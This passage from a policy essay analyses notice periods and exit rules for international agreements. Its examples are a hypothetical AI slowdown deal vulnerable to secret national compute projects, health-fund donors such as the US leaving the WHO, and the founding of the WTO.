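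Monitoring can also help by forcing a cheat to work slowly. In the table, a country that works at half speed to hide what it is doing gains nothing if the others discover it within two months. If it can work at full speed, even immediate discovery leaves the others four months behind, because they need longer to respond than it needs to finish. They would have to respond faster or be able to stop the work, for example by disabling the cheat's chips.

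Growth in computing power could make secret work easier to hide. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives an estimate that a competently run secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power, and supposes that an American one could divert about the same share. Forethought expects the world's capacity to grow a hundredfold under the plan by 2033. If the diverted share stayed the same, the hidden project would then have half as much computing power as the whole world had when the deal began. Inspectors would have to account for an ever larger share of the chips to rule out a secret project of any given size.

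The same essay puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the deal, or is on course to, at around 20 per cent. It also cites a co-author's estimate of a roughly 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown breaks down or seriously degrades in its first ten years. These are personal judgements about an agreement that doesn't exist. If they are even roughly right, such an agreement would need protection against open collapse as well as cheating. A notice period could help only with collapses that begin with a formal announcement.

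Limiting preparation reduces the conflict between protecting the remaining parties and encouraging honest exit. In the example, a full ban on preparation cuts the necessary notice from ten months to four, which a party is more likely to accept. But inspectors must be able to check the ban both before and after anyone gives notice, and the ban burdens all parties throughout the agreement. A ban that also covers the remaining parties would slow their response.

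Releasing the others as soon as one party gives notice protects them without a very long notice period. It also discourages bluffing, since a bluff would free every rival. But it makes honest notice less attractive, because the leaver would still be bound for months while the others went ahead. Allowing the others only to prepare during the notice period would reduce that disadvantage, since they could not use the results before the leaver was free.

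An agreement could also include an escape clause, which Peacock and colleagues distinguish from withdrawal because it releases a member from particular commitments for a time while it remains a party. For example, an AI agreement could let a member temporarily exceed one limit if a country outside the agreement exceeded that limit, with inspectors still present. A member that felt threatened could then lawfully respond faster than by leaving, and its rivals would see what it was doing. But the member could exaggerate the threat, and it would keep whatever it learned while the limit was relaxed.

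### Partners need time to replace money and services

Among competitors, the notice period needed depends on how soon the leaver would gain an advantage. That matters little when a donor leaves a health fund, where the notice period should last as long as the other members need to replace the donor's contribution. The donor must also keep paying during the notice period, which the United States did not do when it left the WHO.

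Suppose a member contributes $3 million a month. For each month it searches, the organisation can arrange new pledges worth $250,000 a month, which begin when the member's payments stop, so it needs a year to replace the whole contribution.

| Notice, with payments continuing | Total shortfall before new pledges cover the gap |
|---|---|
| None | $18 million |
| Six months | $4.5 million |
| Twelve months | None |

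Giving half of the necessary notice prevents three-quarters of the loss, because it removes the months when the shortfall would have been largest. A notice period that is somewhat too short therefore still helps partners, but it may not help competitors if a lead of a few weeks is enough to win.

A departing member's money is often easier to replace than its services. The member may run laboratories, lend specialists or supply data that no other member collects, and training a replacement team can take longer than one budget cycle. An organisation could set a longer notice period for these services than for membership, or require the member to hand over records and train its successors before it leaves.

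Partners also need to worry less about secret breaches, since a treasurer notices a missing payment within weeks. A member that wants to stop paying will normally do so openly, so a longer notice period gives it little reason to hide anything. It may refuse to pay for the extra months, but the organisation can protect itself by collecting dues in advance or holding a reserve equal to several months of its largest member's contribution.

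A powerful partner can still use its exit to pressure the rest. Helfer recounts how the United States and the European Communities did this at the end of the trade talks that created the World Trade Organization. They withdrew from the old General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which gave developing countries special benefits, and joined the new organisation, whose members had to accept a single broad package of obligations. Developing countries then had to accept the package too. More notice would probably have helped them little, because no preparation could have replaced two such large markets.
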